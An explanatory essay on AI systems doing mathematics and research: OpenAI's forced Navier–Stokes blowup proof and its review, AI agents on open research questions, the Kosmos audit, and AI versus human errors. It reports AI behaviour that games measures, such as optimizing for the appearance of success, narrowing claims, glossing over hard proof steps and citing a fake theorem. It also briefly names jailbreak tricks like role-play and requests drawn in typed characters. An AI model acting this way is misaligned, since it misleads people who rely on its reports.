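Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, and Charles Fefferman wrote the official statement of the problem. The statement gives four options, and a proof of any one would solve the problem. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* lists all four for use in Lean.

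| Option | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

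In A and C, the starting flow and the force must also fade quickly at large distances, and the energy of the solution must stay bounded.

C is not the opposite of A, because both can be true. To disprove A, one has to find a smooth starting flow that blows up with f = 0. To prove C, one may also choose the force. A disproof of A would therefore prove C, with zero as the force, so the two cannot both be false. But a proof of C that needs a nonzero force does not show whether A is true.

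An invented equation for a single number *x* shows how that can happen:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*⁴ sin²(π*x*) + f

With f = 0, the right-hand side is zero at every whole number. A solution that starts between two whole numbers therefore stays between them forever, and no solution blows up. With f = 1 and a start at *x* = 0, the force pushes *x* past every whole number. For *n* ≥ 1, getting from *n* to *n* + 1 takes at most 1/*n*² units of time. These times have a finite sum, so *x* becomes infinite in less than 3 units of time. The counterparts of A and C are therefore both true for this equation. If someone switched the force off at any moment before the blowup, *x* would approach the next whole number and never pass it. This example is not evidence about fluids, which might behave either way.

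### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), posted on 8 September. A group of about 10,000 agents, working at once, found the proof. They ran on an internal model, which OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they exchanged messages, read a stored copy of the internet and executed code. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

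OpenAI's staff steered the search. They gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and they passed useful findings between groups. Navier–Stokes began to look promising when the system solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, so the staff moved agents over from other prize problems. The Euler result, in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, uses no external force.

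OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states a theorem that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that sets a fluid at rest in motion so that its top speed becomes infinite at time 1 while its total energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time. Since the whole flow also stays in a bounded region, it fits inside a repeating box, which gives D.

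This construction starts with a flow and derives the force from it. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if f is defined as the left-hand side of the first equation. But if the flow blows up, f normally does too, and C requires a smooth force. The hard part is to design a flow for which the separate terms on that side become infinite but cancel so precisely that their sum stays smooth.

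The flow is a thin vortex. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, upwards and downwards. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core's radius shrinks by a factor of 10, its length shrinks by slightly less, and its speed rises by slightly more. The core loses energy as it speeds up, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows.

In a ring around the core, where the vortex has to join the slower fluid outside, the terms do not cancel by themselves. A series of oscillating pulses fixes this. In a pulse, fluid moving outwards can rotate slightly faster than its surroundings, and fluid moving inwards slightly slower. The extra velocity then averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse still carries angular momentum outwards. OpenAI's agents chose the pulses so that this transport cancels the infinite part of the sum. An exponentially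 small external force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the differences in speed around it.

### How far others have checked the proof

The Lean version is strong evidence that C is true, as long as its statement expresses C correctly, but weaker evidence that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would not weaken the evidence that C holds, but anyone who wants to understand why it holds has to read a manuscript of more than 160 pages that no program has checked.

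Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren have rewritten that argument for human readers in two 2026 papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* constructs the vortex, and *Part II* adds the pulses. They claim no original mathematics, although they introduce a new linear model to explain the core. Two specialists who rebuild a proof from start to finish have a good chance of finding any serious gap, so their account is probably the best evidence so far that the written proof works.

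If the blowup is real, the flow must also violate the condition of every theorem that guarantees smoothness. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (Bouzekri, 2026) proves four new theorems of this kind and tests OpenAI's flow against them. One rules out a blowup if the square of the speed, divided by the product of the viscosity and the local rate of spin, stays below about 0.77 wherever the fluid spins fast. In OpenAI's vortex this ratio grows without limit, and the flow violates the other three conditions too. Bouzekri took the properties of the flow from the manuscript, so the test could have exposed a contradiction but could not confirm that the flow exists.

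By early December the checking was still incomplete. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, notes that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as a November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Clay Institute prize problem. The institute said on 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Port reported on 3 December that the institute had not offered it, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster.

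### What happens when the force is removed

In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, posted on 17 September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) studied flows that share two features with OpenAI's construction. First, the velocity averaged around the axis, and the derivatives of that average, grow no faster than certain rates as the blowup approaches. Second, the flow is exactly symmetric about the axis in a small ball around the point of blowup, though the ball may shrink as the blowup approaches. They proved that a flow with both features stays smooth at that point if the force is real analytic in space and the force and its first two spatial derivatives stay bounded.

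The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere else, but this is not true of every smooth function. For example, the function that equals 0 for *x* ≤ 0 and e^(−1/*x*) for *x* > 0 is smooth, but someone who knew only its values for *x* ≤ 0 could not tell that it is ever nonzero. A force of zero everywhere is analytic, so the theorem applies to it, and OpenAI's blowup cannot occur without a force. One also cannot switch off the force near the point of blowup just before the blowup happens, much as in the toy equation.

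The proof has two stages. The first uses the fact that if the force is analytic, the velocity is also analytic at every moment before the blowup. The difference between the flow and a copy of it rotated about its axis by any angle is then analytic too. This difference is zero inside the symmetric core, so it must be zero throughout the surrounding region. The flow is therefore symmetric there too, which rules out OpenAI's pulses because they vary around the axis. The second stage, which is much longer, shows that a fully symmetric flow with those growth rates does not blow up.

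A month later, Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows with rotationally invariant curl*, answered a question that Constantin and colleagues had left open. The force need not be analytic as long as its curl, the part that can set fluid spinning, is symmetric about the axis.

The September theorem excludes an unforced blowup only for flows with both features, but press accounts made it sound broader. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* in Scientific American, wrote that it showed OpenAI's method "can never be extended to solve the full problem". Constantin and colleagues write that they do not know how to replace exact symmetry in the core with approximate symmetry, so the theorem might not apply to a modified vortex with a slightly uneven core. It also does not apply to entirely different designs. In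 a companion paper, *Regularity for axisymmetric Navier-Stokes with an Euler length* (2026), they write that the unforced question remains open even for flows that are symmetric everywhere. They also do not claim to have verified OpenAI's proof.

### Whether the force belongs in the problem

Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepts that OpenAI has settled the Clay Institute's version, but he told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved." According to Howlett, most experts want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Silvestre thinks the September theorem essentially proves that the version with a force was a different problem from the one they wanted to solve. He is right in the sense that this proof cannot be turned into an answer to their question. But some other flow might still blow up without a force, so the two questions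 could have the same answer.

Diego Córdoba disagrees about the force. Including one makes complete sense to him because "all fluids we know of are under some kind of external force," as he told Howlett. His point is fair about stirring but not about gravity, the most familiar example. Gravity is the gradient of a potential, so one can merge it with the pressure term ∇p, and the velocity then obeys the equations with f = 0. C therefore needs a force that does more than pull everything downwards.

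Howlett describes OpenAI's force as unlike anything that could occur in the real world. The force is certainly artificial, since one finds it by designing a flow and computing the force that flow requires. But being smooth without being analytic does not make it unphysical, because no measurement could distinguish it from a sufficiently close analytic force. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) gives another reason for caution about Howlett's description. Starting from OpenAI's theorem, it shows that one can cut a small hole in any smooth flow, place a shrunken copy of the blowup inside and adjust the force to match. The adjustment can be as small as one likes under a sufficiently weak measure of size, but not under stricter ones. The result also does not mean that a force chosen at random would cause a blowup.

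Human experts had chosen this route before OpenAI did. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it for fluids without viscosity, using a force that adds small disturbances on ever finer scales, which the flow then amplifies. Their early forces were rough, and much of the later work went into making them smooth. With Fan Zheng they extended the method to Navier–Stokes equations with a much weaker form of viscosity, as *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) recounts. On 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a blowup for the Euler equations with a fully smooth force. They also used AI. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on drafts the pair kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denies doing so. Martínez-Zoroa concedes that most other groups were considering the case without a force.

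### Whether the AI made an error

Fefferman's statement lists the force as an option, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been pursuing it for years. OpenAI's staff put C and D into the prompts, so the agents that proved C had been asked to prove C or D. These facts are hard to reconcile with Howlett's claim that the language model "found and exploited a loophole in the framing of the question". Aletheia, by contrast, had to choose between meanings of "convolution" by itself and often chose a wrong one.

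The project as a whole somewhat resembles this kind of error. If each version of a problem goes to a different group and the first success is announced, the easiest version will tend to be solved first, and C is logically no harder than disproving A. But people chose to work this way, and they reported which version had been solved. The proof answers the official question but not the one most fluid mathematicians cared about, a difference that goes back to the problem statement of 2000. Whichever question was intended, it seems wrong to count this as an AI error.

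Readers of the announcement could still misunderstand what was proved. OpenAI opened by claiming a solution to "the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem" and then explained the question without mentioning a force. The force appears only in the section on the result, shortly before the company names C and D. It is also missing from the manuscript's abstract. An expert can infer it from the phrase "starts from rest", because a fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest, but few other readers would.

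The headlines of 8 September were mostly accurate about the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) and Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, both describe the official problem and are right if the proof stands. A day later, Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, was more careful about whether the proof stands. Reporters' explanations of the result were less accurate. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the model had proved the equations "fatally flawed". Smithsonian Magazine called the problem a yes or no question, to be settled by proving that solutions are always smooth or by finding one case where they aren't. That would be a good description if all four options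 excluded a force, but C and D allow one, so finding such a case can leave open whether A is true. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted on 9 September that the published documents narrowed the claim.

### A later claim without a force

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no external force. If they are right, A is false, and C follows with f = 0, so Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls their result stronger than OpenAI's. The result is compatible with the theorem of Constantin and colleagues, which implies that the new flow lacks at least one of the two features they singled out.

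Nobody outside the team had checked the claim by late November, when Hindustan Times reported on it. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released.

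## AI agents given empirical research questions

Fefferman's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem spells out what would count as an answer, but empirical questions seldom come with such a statement. No program can check the answer to an empirical question line by line. Someone has to decide whether the researcher measured the right thing, and the best judge is often a person who has worked on the same question.

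*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two machine-learning papers under submission to the NeurIPS conference. Each question went to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The original papers were not yet public, so the agents could not find their results online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

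### A space of personality traits

One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's persona, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour, and control it as a position in a "trait space". The agent had to do this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual alternative, steering, alters the model's internal signals while it runs. The agent had to provide a way to shift behaviour in a chosen direction, evidence on whether the directions are independent or can be combined, and at least one test on behaviour it had not trained directly.

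The agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained models further on text showing each trait and treated the resulting change in the weights as that trait's direction. Repeated runs for one trait gave more similar directions than runs for different traits. But the agent's main claim failed when it gave a competing steering method the same training budget, and the agent more or less conceded in the final paper that changing the weights worked no better.

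David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the original paper, objected mainly to the evidence. He said the traits looked hand-picked and the results did not extend to a set of ten. He thought the agent failed to produce the harmful behaviour it was trying to study largely because it used so few training texts. To score a trait, the agent counted how many of a model's words appeared on a list for that trait, which Africa called "a weak and potentially circular measure". A model trained on text full of typically formal words will probably use more of them, even if it has not become more formal in any other way.

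The closest thing to a mismatch appears in a side comment that Africa said he would leave out of a real review. He wrote that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", which was partly to build a space that researchers could search when training future personas. The agent had attempted everything listed in the brief, but the brief did not mention that purpose. Kimball's clients also left out why they needed the answer, though here the omission may have been deliberate, since the authors were trying not to hint at promising approaches.

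### A detector for failing predictions

The other question concerned prior-fitted networks, or PFNs, which fill in a missing column of a table. For example, given records of patients with and without a disease, a PFN can predict which new patients have it, without any training on that table. Its accuracy drops if the new patients differ too much from the recorded ones, and it gives no warning. The agent had to design a detector that compares labelled records with new, unlabelled ones and raises an alarm when accuracy has dropped materially. The detector also had to rely on a property specific to PFNs, so that the same idea would fail or work less well on other models.

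The agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside a PFN give a detector no advantage. The paper instead proposed a test that uses only the PFN's predictions.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called the general claim a "huge leap". The failure of a few signals does not show that every signal fails. Nguyen also said that the signals the agent tried do not work in his experience, so the agent's measurements were probably right, but they supported a much narrower claim.

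He was also unimpressed by the proposed test. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones. As far as he could tell, it repeated published methods, and the paper described it in two incompatible ways.

The agent also claimed that no detector can notice a change in how the labels depend on the inputs if the inputs look the same. This is true, and showing it doesn't require an experiment. If a disease becomes twice as common among patients whose records look the same as before, the unlabelled records won't show the change. But the claim gives no information about the changes that a detector could catch.

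### What kind of failures these were

The reviewers did not classify their objections, so sorting them takes some judgement.

| Kind of objection | Trait space | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or contradictory result | None identified | Two incompatible descriptions of the proposed test |
| Evidence too weak for the conclusion | Hand-picked traits, small training texts, word-list scores | A general claim based on a few failed signals, and too little real data |
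| Valid result on a narrower or different question | Trait directions that do not serve the intended purpose | A test that does not depend on anything specific to PFNs |
| Other | Dense writing, unclear benefit | Dense writing, little that was new |

Few of the reviewers' objections describe a mismatch between the question asked and the question answered, and the reviewers gave these objections little weight. Africa left his out of the formal review. Nguyen criticized the proposed test as unoriginal, although the brief had also ruled out a test that would work on any model. The main problem in both papers was weak evidence.

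Neither paper would have passed a casual check. Both ran over the conference's page limit, and the one on traits had no plots of its results in the main text. The agents had to submit their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. In its last report on the detector paper, the reviewer wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is almost exactly Nguyen's point. Hsu's condition, by contrast, got past several AI verifiers and a referee.

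The agents' logs show one way a mismatch between question and answer can develop. When an experiment failed or a reviewer objected, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat. Each change made the paper easier to defend but moved it further from the question. Africa reports that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved on to a narrower and duller one. These agents understood the question and began with hypotheses that both sets of authors found reasonable, whereas Aletheia went wrong at the start by choosing an easy reading of the problem.

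Unlike Aletheia, which could stop without an answer, these agents had to hand in a paper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this requirement may have pushed the detector agent towards a negative result, though they think a human researcher would have abandoned the dead ends much sooner. They found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a better conclusion. They spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to their summary in AI as Normal Technology.

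The team also gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. It improved on the earlier work by finding a real dataset in which the circumstances had changed, and it recorded its hypotheses in advance. But it too ended with a negative finding, and the team judged its experiments too small and its contribution not new. The team does not report a score from the original authors for this run. The run suggests that the weakness is not limited to one model, but it adds little about mismatches.

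Two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months on their own answers, which makes them good judges of what they had meant to ask, but they might treat any departure from their approach as missing the point. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that this could have affected the design. The team planned to repeat the work with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

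### An audit of 102 statements by Kosmos

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, works with data that scientists have already collected. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and the system runs for up to twelve hours, sending some agents to analyse the data and others to search the literature (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final reports links to the code or paper behind it.

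Kosmos's developers asked expert scientists to mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The developers do not give the number of graders. The graders did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. They tried to reproduce data analysis claims independently and looked for support for literature claims in published work. Those grading interpretations judged whether each was a reasonable inference from the report. They had to assume that the summary of results they received was correct, and they were not to analyse any data.

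| Type of statement | Supported | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The developers published only the percentages and the total, so the counts here are inferred from those figures. With only nineteen interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent, even if they were a random sample.

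Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* uses the overall figure to claim that 79.4 per cent of the system's "conclusions" are accurate. But more than half of the statements were results of calculations. The interpretations are closer to what most readers would call conclusions, and the graders supported only 11 of them.

Two of the refuted statements come from a study of mice in which switching on certain brain cells lowers body temperature and protects the brain from injury. One gives a wrong number, and the other makes an inference that goes too far. In the first, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the mice that researchers had kept warm. A grader who redid the analysis found only a weak correlation and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up values from different mice.

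In the other case the grader accepted the numbers. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 per cent of one family of membrane fats in the cold mice and 30.0 per cent in the warm ones. Kosmos interpreted this as a sign that the brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold. The grader pointed out that the untreated mice were in between, at 30.6 per cent. Most of the gap therefore comes from the warm mice being below the untreated ones, and it may be too small to matter.

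The developers think the low score for interpretations is probably due to Kosmos's "propensity to conflate statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones". The audit did not measure this tendency, because the graders judged whether each inference was reasonable, not whether it was valuable. The developers also acknowledge that the audit does not show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to be informative. A statement could therefore earn full marks even if it came from an unnecessary analysis.

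Researchers gave the AI agent Kosmos measurements of neurons from eight maps of nervous systems, covering five species, and asked what the species had in common. After rescaling, the distributions fell onto a single curve. Kosmos then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from exactly the same distribution, and concluded that the distributions differed. Its developers call that conclusion erroneous but do not explain the error. Sample size is a likely reason. With 10,000 neurons in each sample, a difference of as little as 2 percentage points in the share of neurons below some value is statistically significant. The test was valid for checking whether the distributions were identical, but the researchers wanted to know whether they had broadly the same shape. Other analyses in the same run did reach the main findings of the human study.

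The audit covers a system from 2025, so its figures may not hold for later ones such as *OpenScientist* (2026), an open-source agent for biomedical research that some of the same scientists helped develop.

### A correct calculation that points the wrong way

A data analysis can be exactly reproducible and still mislead, because researchers often cannot measure the quantity they care about and measure a stand-in instead. Suppose an agent is given the records of 1,000 pneumonia patients and asked whether a new antibiotic works better than the standard one. It finds that 335 of the 500 patients who took the new drug recovered within two weeks (67 per cent), compared with 410 of the 500 who took the standard drug (82 per cent). If the drugs were equally good and doctors had assigned them at random, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million trials. The agent reports that the new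 drug is worse.

But the doctors had not assigned the drugs at random. They gave the new one mostly to patients who were already severely ill:

| Condition before treatment | New drug | Standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 of 100 recovered (95%) | 360 of 400 recovered (90%) |
| Severe | 240 of 400 recovered (60%) | 50 of 100 recovered (50%) |
| All patients | 335 of 500 recovered (67%) | 410 of 500 recovered (82%) |

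The new drug did better than the standard drug by 5 percentage points among mild cases and by 10 among severe cases. It did worse overall because 80 per cent of the patients who took it were severely ill, compared with 20 per cent of those who took the standard drug. Severity was a confounder because it affected both the choice of drug and the chance of recovery.

A fair comparison applies each drug's recovery rates to the same mix of patients. Half of the 1,000 patients had mild pneumonia and half had severe, so the expected recovery rate is (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5 per cent on the new drug and (90 + 50)/2 = 70 per cent on the standard one. The new drug was 15 points behind before this adjustment and is 7.5 points ahead after it.

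Rerunning the agent's code will give the same recovery rates, 67 and 82 per cent. These rates correctly show which group of patients recovered more often, but the agent used them to answer the intended question, which is what each drug does to a given patient. Under the Kosmos audit's rules, a grader would have to mark the statement that fewer patients recovered on the new drug as supported. A grader judging the interpretation that the drug is worse might well suspect confounding, but could not split the data to check.

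Splitting the data by severity can also be wrong. Suppose the doctors recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the drug works by keeping mild cases from becoming severe. Splitting would then understate the drug's benefit, because it would treat the cases the drug kept mild as if they would have been mild anyway. The table would look the same whether the doctors recorded severity before or after treatment began. Choosing between the two analyses requires knowing when they recorded severity and how they chose the drug, and the data may not include either fact.

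### Stand-ins in the Kosmos discoveries

Researchers studying cooled mice wanted to know which metabolic changes might explain cooling's protective effect. The dataset recorded the amounts of various substances in the brain at a single moment. Kosmos found more of certain building blocks of DNA and RNA and less of their precursors. It concluded that cells were probably recycling old material faster, and it tried to rule out that they were making more from scratch.

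The amount of a molecule in a cell doesn't reliably show how fast the cell makes it. If a cell makes 10 molecules a minute and each lasts 2 minutes, about 20 will be present at any time. If production drops to 8 a minute but each molecule lasts 3 minutes, the amount rises to about 24. Mitchener and colleagues make this objection to Kosmos's argument about production from scratch, which they say would need measurements over time. The same objection applies to the recycling.

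The human team that collected the data had cautiously reached a similar conclusion about recycling from the same amounts. For the fifteen most important substances, Kosmos's estimates of the changes matched the team's almost perfectly. This is good evidence that Kosmos calculated correctly, but it cannot show that recycling sped up, because both analyses inferred the speed of recycling from those amounts.

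In another study, the scientists chose the stand-in themselves. They asked Kosmos which blood proteins cause or prevent fibrosis, a kind of scarring, in the heart, and told it to use T1, a measurement from magnetic resonance scans, in place of fibrosis. Kosmos used genetic differences between people to estimate each protein's effect and found that higher levels of the protein SOD2 lower T1. A separate human analysis found the same effect. Each analysis identified 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same, with almost identical estimated effects for those 31.

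But T1 also rises when heart tissue swells with fluid. If SOD2 reduced the swelling but not the scarring, both analyses would still have produced the same numbers. The developers write, with suitable caution, that SOD2 "may" reduce fibrosis, and laboratory experiments were under way when they published. If Kosmos was wrong to treat T1 as a measure of scarring, the human analysts made the same mistake.

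## How these errors compare with the errors of human experts

Human analysts made the same possible mistake about heart scarring as Kosmos, but many people who work with language models believe that the models make kinds of mistakes that experts do not. If they are right, scientists who check AI work the way they usually check one another's will miss some AI mistakes.

### The argument that AI errors differ in kind

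Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human mistakes follow patterns that other people can predict. People tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know, and someone who slips on one calculus problem will probably slip on others. They make more mistakes when they are tired, and they often say so when they are out of their depth. Schneier and Sanders think that a language model's mistakes are spread almost evenly over its knowledge, and that it gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. For example, a model might correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then make a basic error about what money is.

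Readers of research depend on such patterns when they take technical skill as a sign that an author understood the question. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) makes a similar point about reliability, which mathematicians learn to judge by intuition in papers written by people. It argues that mathematicians would be better off with ten papers they could trust completely than with a hundred papers from a system, of which 99 were entirely correct.

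Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that where a human author struggled, the text usually keeps some "natural friction" that shows readers where to slow down, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that the author has plainly rewritten several times. An AI system that polishes its prose can remove this clue by making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao also gives a reason to expect mismatches, though he does not test it. Generative AI, he writes, optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output, so it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing measured.

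He was blunter in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he said that errors in AI proofs are often subtle, but that once you spot them "they're really stupid", and no human would have made them. He thinks the models lack the sense of smell that warns a mathematician when something is off. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao* gives a possible cause, which is that mathematicians publish their successes and keep quiet about their false starts, so a model has no record of the trial and error that a graduate student learns from.

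This instinct should also help experts notice when they have answered the wrong question. A number theorist who proved a famous open conjecture in half a page would probably reread the conjecture before telling anyone. Buzzard reacted this way to the proof of problem 124, while Aletheia's verifier passed dozens of answers to questions other than the intended ones. An expert also tends to know which objection colleagues will raise first. Hsu knew that his condition had to deal with Weinberg's theory, but the paper still ran into trouble.

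All this is plausible, but little of it rests on data. Schneier and Sanders argue from examples, and they wrote before most of the systems in these cases existed. Their claim that AI errors are scattered at random also fits research mathematics badly. Aletheia's mismatches clustered around undefined terms and faulty problem statements, which could also mislead a person, though there is no human error rate to compare them with.

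Schneier and Sanders themselves list ways models resemble people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes the results of opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people do. Some of the tricks that make a model break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters, would not fool a person.

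### How people replace a hard question with an easier one

In a common human error that psychologists call attribute substitution, someone who has to judge one property of a thing instead judges another that comes to mind more easily, often without noticing the switch. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described it in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002).

One of their examples is an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. They gave 114 graduate students in psychology a short character sketch of a student called Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull and fond of corny puns. The participants ranked nine fields of study by how likely Tom was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in them, and a third estimated how many students each field had. Field size should strongly affect the likelihood, because a large field has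 more students of every type. But the likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the resemblance rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, and −0.65 with the estimates of field size.

The minus sign means little, because Kahneman had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields. The figure of 0.97 matters more, because the participants were training for a profession that uses statistics and had in effect answered a question about resemblance. They did so in minutes, however, while researchers writing a paper have months to notice that they have changed the question. Kimball's consultants and Erdős's wording of problem 124 suggest that experts do not always use that time.

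Experts also write down questions and theorems that differ from the ones they mean. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated the main results of 50 papers in one of the field's most selective journals into a formal language. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes, and reviewed what the models found. In seven of the papers, the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one that specialists would supply without thinking. A system that read such a theorem literally could refute it and be technically correct.

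The same audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations (22 per cent), although people had made and reviewed them by hand. That is not far from the 27 per cent or more that Zhang and colleagues found for an agent built on GPT-5.2. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the people translated research papers and the agent translated textbooks. But they give no sign that losing a statement's meaning is a mistake specific to AI.

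Ordinary errors are common in published papers too. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers about AI, and human experts confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. One was a proof that treated a function of a sum as equal to the sum of the functions, when the function of the sum could be smaller. The checker was looking for objective mistakes like this one, so it probably would not have flagged a paper that correctly answered the wrong question.

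### What referees found in AI proofs

The most detailed expert reports on AI proofs come from First Proof, which held an informal trial in February 2026 and then two refereed rounds. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems from 28 May to 1 June on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never put online. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and a harness from UCLA relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. No person helped the systems, and at least two specialists reviewed each submission without knowing which system had produced it.

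Of the 39 submissions, the editors rated 5 essentially flawless, judged that 12 needed minor revisions and 3 needed major ones, and rejected 19. Most of the 22 that were rejected or needed major revisions failed because of false claims or missing steps. One submission credited the problem's author with a theorem that amounted to the answer, then deduced the answer from it. Two others tried to prove the opposite of what was true.

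Going by the editors' summaries, only three of the failures look like mismatches. On problem 4, in metric geometry, the UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. On problem 10, referees said the harness's submission did not answer the problem and also lacked rigour. On the same problem, Momus invented a definition of the central concept, so its strategy was unrelated to the question. This resembles Aletheia's trouble with "convolution", except that Momus's definition was simply wrong.

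This kind of error was much more common on the Erdős problems, where 50 of Aletheia's 63 valid answers missed the intended question. In First Proof, 17 submissions passed, and among the rest the clearest case of proving something else is the weaker theorem on problem 4. First Proof tested newer systems, which may explain part of the difference, but its problems were also much better prepared. *First Proof* (2026), the organizers' paper on the February trial, says that they chose to begin with well-formed statements. For the second batch, the people who posed the problems also had to write out full solutions. Mismatches probably depend at least as much on how well the question was prepared as on the system that answers it.

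The referees did report something close to what Tao describes. AI solutions tended to treat the routine parts in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest step, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 was readable, but it replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph citing irrelevant works. On problem 5, it correctly identified the key point but justified it by misquoting a theorem. The theorem guarantees a property almost everywhere, but the proof needed it everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

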